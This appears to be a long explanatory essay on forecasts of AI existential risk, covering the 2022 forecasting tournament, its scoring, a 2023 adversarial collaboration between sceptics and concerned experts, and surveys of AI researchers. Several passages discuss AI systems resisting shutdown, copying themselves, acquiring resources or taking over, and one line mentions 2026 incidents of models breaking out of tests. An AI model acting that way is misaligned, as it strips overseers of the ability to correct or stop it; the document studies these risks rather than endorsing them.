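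## The 2022 tournament on existential risk, and its first scoring

The people who graded Ray Kurzweil and the science-fiction writers had to decide, long afterwards, what each prediction meant. Philip Tetlock's team tried to prevent that problem. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts gave probabilities on dated questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future.

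### Who took part and what they were paid for

The organisers advertised for experts on blogs and Twitter and approached universities and laboratories, then chose 80 from hundreds of applicants based on their publications and work history. Of these, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that treats human extinction as one of the most urgent problems to work on, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' answers are therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

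Participants first made their forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and after another round of debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. This let the organisers compare participants' views before and after the superforecasters and experts debated each other.

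The tournament offered prizes for good written reasoning as well as for accuracy. Because a prize for persuasion alone might reward a clever argument for a wrong answer, the organisers tried out bonuses for participants whose reasoning was persuasive and whose forecasts were also accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Such bonuses work for questions about 2024, but for questions about 2100 the organisers needed a reward that did not depend on the outcome.

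### Rewarding honest answers about 2100

The organisers used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had recommended for such questions in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. In the method's basic form, an organiser randomly splits skilled forecasters into two teams and asks each team to predict the other's median answer. Forecasters can get their scores within days.

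Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 5%, and believes that the other team is just as careful and has the same evidence. Her best guess at their median is then 5% too, so she scores best by estimating the real chance as well as she can. If everyone does this, nobody can gain by changing only their own answer, which game theorists call an equilibrium. But if all the forecasters expected each other to write 1% without thinking, writing 1% would score just as well, so that is an equilibrium too. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They regard reciprocal scores as an imperfect substitute for accuracy, to be trusted only where there is statistical evidence that such scores improve forecasts.

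The argument also fails for a forecaster who thinks she knows something the others don't. If she believes the chance is 20% but expects them to say 2%, she scores highest by predicting 2%. In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. More accurate predictions of the two groups' answers earned a higher reciprocal score, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. A dissenter could therefore state her own view without lowering her score, but she earned nothing extra for being right about 2100.

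The superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than the experts, and within both groups the people with higher scores gave lower odds of catastrophe. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The AI experts' median was 3% for the whole group and 0.24% for the top fifth, though that fifth had only five people.

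If skill at predicting other forecasters goes with skill at predicting events, these results favour the lower estimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock report that the two are closely linked on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds over eight decades. However, the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and the superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that they may have known what the others would say, because they are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

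### The forecasts for AI

The main questions about AI were about catastrophe and extinction. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and extinction meant that it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The medians come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
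| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' median forecast is between five and six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives roughly the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Medians don't combine exactly, but this suggests that the groups disagreed much more about the chance of a catastrophe than about the chance that one would lead to extinction.

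The very small percentages may depend on how the organisers asked the question. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Superforecasters are used to probabilities and many of the experts had settled views, so the effect on them was probably much smaller. Even so, it would be unwise to read much into the difference between 0.0001% and 0.001%.

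Neither question is about loss of control. If AI systems took over every government without killing anyone, the answer to both would be no. If generals fully in control of their AI used it to fight a war that killed a billion people, the catastrophe question could resolve as yes. The forecasts cover only the deadliest sudden takeovers and some disasters in which nobody loses control of a machine. They leave out gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their influence over decades and still live long lives.

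According to one team's summary, perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily hard. Another team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples number about ten thousand. An AI system may have little reason to hunt them down. This is a good argument for a low extinction forecast like the superforecasters', but it offers no reassurance about control, because a system that ignored the Sahara could still dominate everywhere else.

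Some teams drew on the same history as the people who graded the futurists. One cited Kurzweil as an example of bold claims about AI that had not worked out. Another raised Drexler's grey goo as a way AI might kill people, but acknowledged that he had since played down the danger. A participant on a third team answered the point about past failures by listing AI systems of 2022 that they thought most researchers would have considered very unlikely ten years earlier.

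The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but about a fifth as likely to cause extinction (0.074% against 0.38%). When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a larger share than AI when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. They may have thought AI was the smaller danger but the more neglected one. So groups that disagree widely about probabilities can still largely agree about what to fund next.

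### How little the debate changed

The two groups argued for months with money at stake, and neither changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published paper on the tournament, that this would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners. Ideal reasoners should treat an informed opponent's disagreement as evidence and move at least some way towards the opponent's view.

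Their explanation is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome will come too late to show whether they were right. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The paper's abstract doesn't report a similar test of the least worried participants, who may also have been biased. In 2023, the institute separately studied the underlying reasons for the disagreement with a smaller group.

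Fatigue probably played a part too. About half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants later said that they had already been working for months when the groups merged, that posting on the forum was optional by then, and that long comment threads were a poor way to work through such complicated questions. The result therefore shows that this debate failed to change minds, but a better-organised one might do more.

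### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, Forecasting Research Institute staff could score 38 of the 172 questions. (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts only 59 questions, presumably because it treats a question asked for several dates as one.) Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it by more. On three standard tests for language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, they had given these probabilities to what happened:

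| Observed result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so participants had seen much less of what language models could do than forecasters have since. Later forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey of forecasts made only about a year ahead. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low.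 The shorter horizon must have helped, so these results don't show that people have become better at forecasting three years ahead.

In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, about 60 times the actual amount.

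The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in AI and in these two climate technologies. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. This could mean that AI experts understood their field better, or that specialists tend to be hopeful about their own subject and the AI specialists happened to work in a field that advanced quickly. The climate experts were different people, and there were only nine of them, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

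Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly that between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have fallen at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

But individual participants were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Neither is much use for forecasting an AI catastrophe, because there is no trend to extend and a prediction of "no change" gives zero probability to anything that has never happened.

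The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, because some individual errors cancel out. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but none that it beat a forecast that extended the trend. If its advantage over individuals holds for longer horizons, a group's median deserves more trust than any one member's forecast. It still can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, as the AI results show.

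### What the olympiad result is worth

AI systems reached gold-level performance at the olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, so the outcome favours the experts' forecast by about 3.7 to 1. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should now give the experts about a 79% chance.

Brier scores make the difference look smaller. The experts' forecast scores 0.914², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' scores 0.977², or about 0.95. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Both groups thought the actual outcome was unlikely, though the experts gave it a higher probability.

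The question was useful mainly because the unlikely outcome, a gold-level result, occurred. Without one by then, the evidence would have favoured the superforecasters by only about 1.07 to 1.

The four AI results are not independent, so multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, overstates the evidence. Faster progress in language models would raise the scores on all four at once, and someone who underestimated that progress would be wrong on all four for the same reason. If this common cause explains nearly everything, the four results together provide little more evidence than one of them, or somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. The true ratio is probably higher than that and well below 65 to 1.

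### Why this does not settle the argument about 2100

The organisers had hoped to use near-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

That is weaker evidence than it may appear. With only 38 questions, many of them related, luck has a large influence on who looks accurate and would hide any modest link between accuracy and worry. The overall score also combines questions on AI with questions on climate and weapons, so someone could understand AI very well and still have a middling score. The finding rules out a strong link between measured accuracy and worry among these participants, but it doesn't show that the worried and the unworried are equally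 likely to be right.

Another problem was that the two groups gave similar answers to many of the short-range questions, though they disagreed strongly about the dangers those questions were meant to foreshadow. Where they agreed about 2024, even accurate scoring of that year's outcomes can't show which group forecast better.

The groups did disagree about the speed of AI, but being right about speed would not make a group right about control. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

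Suppose the olympiad result and everything since convinced every superforecaster that AGI will arrive by 2070. By their own answers, they should then put the risk of extinction at about 1%, which is half of what the experts gave without assuming AGI. The rest of the gap depends on whether AGI would resist being switched off, whether people would let it run critical systems, and whether it could do enough damage to cause extinction. A model's mathematics scores are some evidence on the last question but hardly any on the other two.

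The superforecasters were further off on the pace of AI progress, the only part of the dispute that anyone has been able to test, so there is now less reason to rely on their low odds of rapid progress. Their reasons for expecting people to survive and contain advanced AI have not yet been tested in a comparable way.

### What resolves in 2030

The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well two or three years ahead also forecast well five to eight years ahead, and whether those who forecast well over the longer period hold different views about extinction.

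Question 51 separates the groups fairly well. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%, so the outcome will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. The question is easy to settle because it depends on one named person, but someone could agree with Bostrom about what AI can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. This question, too, measures progress in AI rather than human control over it.

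Unless a catastrophe happens by 2030, we will learn almost nothing from the questions about one, because both groups thought it very unlikely. Both also expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, so we won't be able to distinguish the groups by that count either. Other questions cover global temperature, solar and wind power, and the prices and volumes that participants misjudged for 2024.

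One of the economic questions comes closer to measuring a gradual loss of control. It is about the share of people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, who will be working or looking for work. A sharp fall that ageing populations and early retirement didn't explain would be consistent with the first step of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which institutions stop needing people's work, but it would not show that people had lost the power to change course.

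## The 2023 project that brought sceptics and worried experts together

After the 2022 tournament, some readers thought the superforecasters had never fully absorbed the arguments for worrying about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a couple of months of discussing AI alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough, even for a smart person. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their outlook. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a much smaller group to discuss only AI. The two sides worked together to find the cruxes of their disagreement, a method known as adversarial collaboration.

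Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, considered four explanations for the deadlock. The two sides might have engaged too little or misunderstood each other. They might disagree about what will happen by 2030, or about what will happen in the longer run. Or they might have disagreements about how the world works that extend well beyond AI.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

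Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had taken part in the tournament, had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for their reasoning or willingness to collaborate. The other eleven, whom the organisers called "concerned", were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then searched more widely.

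This was a sensible way to find people who could argue the worried side well, but like the tournament's experts, they don't represent AI researchers in general. A different funder might have recommended people with different fears.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. Because of the difference in hours and reading, the project was a better test of whether worried experts could persuade sceptics than of the reverse.

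### How far the forecasts moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world population stayed below 1 million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
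| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

Little of this movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the sceptics as a group did not clearly become more worried.

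Like the tournament's questions, this one would resolve as no if AI systems took power, suddenly or gradually, but left most people alive and the economy running. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to see that kind of takeover as more likely relative to a catastrophe, not because they were less worried about control. One reader of the results made a related complaint, estimating that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

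Small shifts in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, reports that about 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, which is not possible for questions about the year 2100. The subtitle of the institute's 2024 report mentions the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues changed this to its "limits" in the peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

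### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The arguments each group listed for the other side closely matched the other side's own list. Both groups knew, for instance, that sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that worried experts thought nobody knew how to give an AI system safe goals.

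Yael, a concerned participant (all the names are pseudonyms), wrote that both extinction and avoiding extinction look "conjunctive", meaning that each depends on many things all happening. Which outcome seems to need more steps depends on what a person takes as the default. Someone who expects people to survive by default will think a catastrophe needs a long chain of failures, while someone who expects advanced AI to be deadly by default will think survival needs a long chain of successes. The two sides didn't agree on the default, so counting steps couldn't settle the argument.

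Rosenberg and colleagues regard the matching lists as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem, which seems about right. Some participants still complained that the other side had misread them, and someone can repeat an argument accurately without appreciating its force. But after 80 hours of work, it is hard to argue that the typical sceptic had never engaged with the case for concern.

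### What a crux is worth

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, they should have been able to find questions whose answers would bring their views closer together by 2030. Organisers and participants suggested about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes and what their forecast of catastrophe would then be.

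A good crux has to be capable of changing someone's forecast a lot, and the surprising answer has to be reasonably likely. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that some question will resolve as yes. A yes would lower her forecast to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two forecasts average out at her present one:

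$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

A participant's forecasts after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, must average to her current forecast, because if she expected the answer to lower her forecast on average, she should lower it now. The organisers used this rule to calculate each participant's forecast after a no, instead of asking for it.

To put a value on the question, the organisers measured how much uncertainty its answer would remove. Their figures correspond to a standard measure of uncertainty:

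$$H(p) = -p\log_{10} p - (1-p)\log_{10}(1-p)$$

This measure of uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. In the example, it is 0.244 at her current estimate of 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%. Her expected uncertainty after the answer is 0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264, or about 0.231, about 5% less than before. An infallible oracle who told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all her uncertainty, so this question is worth about a twentieth as much to her as the oracle.

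That was roughly the value of the best question for a typical concerned participant. For a typical sceptic, the best question was worth nearly a tenth as much as the oracle. Many questions were worth nothing. For example, in the data that the Forecasting Research Institute published with the project, a sceptic called Eve gave a 15% chance to a cybersecurity breach that killed or injured at least 100 people before 2030, but her forecast of catastrophe was 3% whether or not the breach happened.

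A low starting forecast also limits how much anyone can expect to change it. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because that possibility alone would put today's forecast above 0.1%. So the sceptics would have expected only small changes in percentage points even if the organisers had found excellent questions.

Some of the most popular topics in public debate turned out to be poor cruxes. The median member of each group would learn nothing about the risk from finding out whether US economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or whether the US government required companies to test AI systems before deployment. Many participants thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising or had little to do with AI risk.

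For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimates.

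Rosenberg and colleagues think people treat a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of new evidence. This is a reasonable way to learn about a technical subject. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group may be slow to respond to evidence it already has.

The other leading questions also differed between the groups. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research and from a war between major powers, which would raise their median forecast to 40%. The sceptics would learn more from technologies capable of killing everyone, or from an AI system that swung an election by itself. With eleven people on each side, and often only ten minutes for each answer, most of the rankings could easily be due to chance. The organisers also didn't ask how forecasts would change if several of these questions resolved as yes, and a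 combination might close much more of the gap than any one alone.

### An evaluator's verdict on AI autonomy

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether, by 31 December 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic put the chance of such a conclusion at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question, in one of two very similar wordings, would reduce disagreement more than any other.

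The pair in the middle of the range on this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's odds to get a 22% chance of a yes. The expected gap is then about 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, only one point smaller than the current gap. On their logarithmic scale for disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

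The question does so little to narrow the gap between Blake and Yael because Blake's forecast barely changes with either answer, and a yes would widen the gap in percentage points. The gap narrows only if the answer is no and Yael becomes less worried. Under her own estimate of a 31.5% chance of a yes, the expected gap would not shrink, since her possible rises and falls cancel out. The expected gap shrinks in the calculation because Blake's lower estimate makes a no more likely. So the question helps mainly because the two disagree about whether AI systems will soon have these abilities.

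Other pairs would converge more. The question would remove about 23% of the disagreement between Flint, a sceptic who gave it a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant who gave it 55%. A few pairs would expect to disagree more once they knew the answer. Some concerned participants would find a yes reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities while people could still respond.

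The question runs until the end of 2030, so it can't resolve as no before then. It could resolve as yes earlier, but only if an evaluator concludes that models have all three abilities. The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke out of tests do not meet that condition by themselves.

The wording is also ambiguous. A reader pointed out that avoiding shutdown could mean either renting space from several cloud companies, so that new copies replace any that someone deletes, or breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder. A sceptic called James objected that a model might only barely have all three abilities. If a yes is based on the easier version, sceptics could reasonably say they learned little from it, and the two sides could end up arguing about what the test measured.

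### Four disagreements about the longer run

Both groups expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

One disagreement was about how quickly AI would surpass people in everything that matters. The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks to remain beyond AI, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought machines would master physical skills much later than reasoning, that training data might run out, and that firms would take years to adopt what laboratories had built. The concerned group expected AI to speed up AI research, so that systems slightly better than people would soon lead to systems far better. They didn't think an AI system would need robots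 to do damage, because it could bribe or blackmail people, or act through computers. The sceptics' point about adoption is strong if the danger depends on AI being used throughout the economy, but it matters much less if one system in one laboratory could do the damage.

They also disagreed about what goals a very capable AI system would have. The sceptics thought the range of possible goals was enormous and that few of them required killing anyone. Gus suggested that a machine might just as readily spend all its time on pure mathematics. Others argued that deception and violence are costly, and that systems trained on human writing would probably pick up human values. The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. On this view, a system could kill people without hating them, either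 because they got in its way or because it used up what they need to live. Several sceptics accepted that this was possible but did not think anyone had shown it was likely.

This disagreement appears to matter a great deal, because the groups' survey answers were furthest apart on scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would do so unintentionally, while the sceptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%. The figures for people deliberately using AI to cause extinction were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

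As in the tournament, the sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. Riley replied that a system willing to kill 60% of humanity would probably not care about sparing the rest, and might kill them by taking over energy and materials. This dispute explains only part of the gap between the groups. The concerned group's median forecast was still 32 times the sceptics' when the question was about the death of more than 60% of people, for which survivors in remote places hardly mattered.

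The last disagreement was about how well society would respond. Sceptics expected warning signs before AI became deadly, and James thought even imperfect safeguards would do a lot of good. The concerned group expected commercial and national rivalry to make developers careless. Teshi, for example, thought the leading laboratories were neglecting simple safety measures already available to them. Yet three of the concerned participants became less worried because society reacted to GPT-4 better than they had expected. This is weak evidence for the sceptics' view, since those early reactions may not last or lead to effective rules.

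A single event that would test these expectations is hard to find. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant did. But they disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

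### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of harms that AI might cause over a much longer period. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
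| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of these harms by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies that the sceptics put the chance of serious harm at 30% and the concerned group puts it at 40%. So the groups largely agree that AI could go badly wrong, but disagree about when. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The groups agreed less than it appears, because they were adding up different harms. Before 2100, extinction accounts for very roughly two-fifths of the concerned group's total and less than a hundredth of the sceptics'. No one has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, and Gus called long-term forecasts of this kind "very unreliable".

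Another question was closer to the issue of control. Participants estimated the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power relative to people as people had relative to other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen. The change could be sudden or gradual, and some participants didn't think it would necessarily be bad. A reader asked whether this shift would include cases where people follow the advice of AI systems that serve their interests, or slowly merge with machines. People who could still dismiss their AI advisers would not have lost control, so 2045 isn't necessarily the year in which the concerned group expects humans to lose control.

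### Different starting points

The sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, which makes the rapid end of humanity look very unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that when humans, a more intelligent species, spread around the world, large mammals died out on most continents. They argued that if AI becomes much more capable than people, people should expect to be in the mammals' position.

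Each side took its base rate from a different set of past cases. The history of slow change includes no machine that outperforms people at nearly everything. The comparison with mammals leaves out that the mammals didn't design humans, test them or choose what to teach them. A forecaster who thinks both comparisons are partly right has no obvious formula for combining them and could defend a very wide range of answers.

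The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in practice. This helps explain why the METR question was a useful crux, since it would let an evaluator check part of the theory by observation. It also helps explain why 80 hours of reading and discussion had so little effect on the sceptics, who mostly heard more of the kind of argument they already distrusted.

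Ezra Karger, one of the project's leaders, thinks it is useful to make these beliefs explicit even if nobody changes their mind. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he said that policy debates rest on unstated assumptions about the size of the risk, and that both experts and accurate forecasters might be wrong.

The split may also be narrower than the forecasts for 2100 suggest. In a forum discussion titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, wrote that superforecasters and domain experts have so far been "relatively aligned" on the risks AI poses in biology and cybersecurity. Some of that work was unpublished when he wrote, so outsiders couldn't check all of it. If it holds up, the two groups can agree about some specific dangers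 from AI, and temperament alone is unlikely to explain their strong disagreement about extinction.

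## What surveys of AI specialists say, 2016 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute picked its 22 participants in 2023 because they disagreed about AI, so the project could show why people disagree but not how common each view is. Researchers have to survey more specialists to measure that. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the longest series of such surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. She initially surveyed researchers who had published in two venues, then expanded to six venues in 2023.

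| Round | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of human extinction or something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5%, for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
| 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | about 10% | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half the respondents to a 2016 survey gave a chance of 40% or less that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon far surpass people. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. By 2025,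 then, many leading researchers took seriously an idea that half the 2016 respondents had thought unlikely, although the two groups are too different for a direct comparison and someone can call a risk severe without expecting it.

The latest survey round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old.

A median also doesn't show how mixed most respondents' expectations were. In 2023, 68% thought that AI able to outperform people at everything was more likely to turn out well than badly. AI Impacts reported that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the question, between a third and a half of all respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

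### How much the missing answers matter

A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate was worth much. The reader argued that many AI researchers don't worry about the technology and may never have opened the invitation.

In 2023, a third to a half of respondents gave extinction a chance of 10% or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up roughly a fifth to a third of the people invited. That would be much less alarming, but it would still mean that thousands of researchers see a serious chance of disaster.

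Grace, replying to critics of the survey in *FAQ*, thinks the distortion is smaller. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", she offered payment to raise the response rate, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Women replied about two-thirds as often as the average and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often but gave higher estimates of the risk, so having fewer of them would have made the overall result less worrying.

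Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. These respondents probably did not take part out of fear of such machines, and their median answer was also 5%.

This makes it hard to attribute the result to a few committed activists. But if researchers who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, many may be choosing 5% simply because it is a small round number. Asking for odds instead of percentages might also have lowered the figures, as it did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public. Grace treats the figures as rough estimates and thinks they are mainly useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it.

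### When the question mentions control

In 2023, Grace's team asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the answers.

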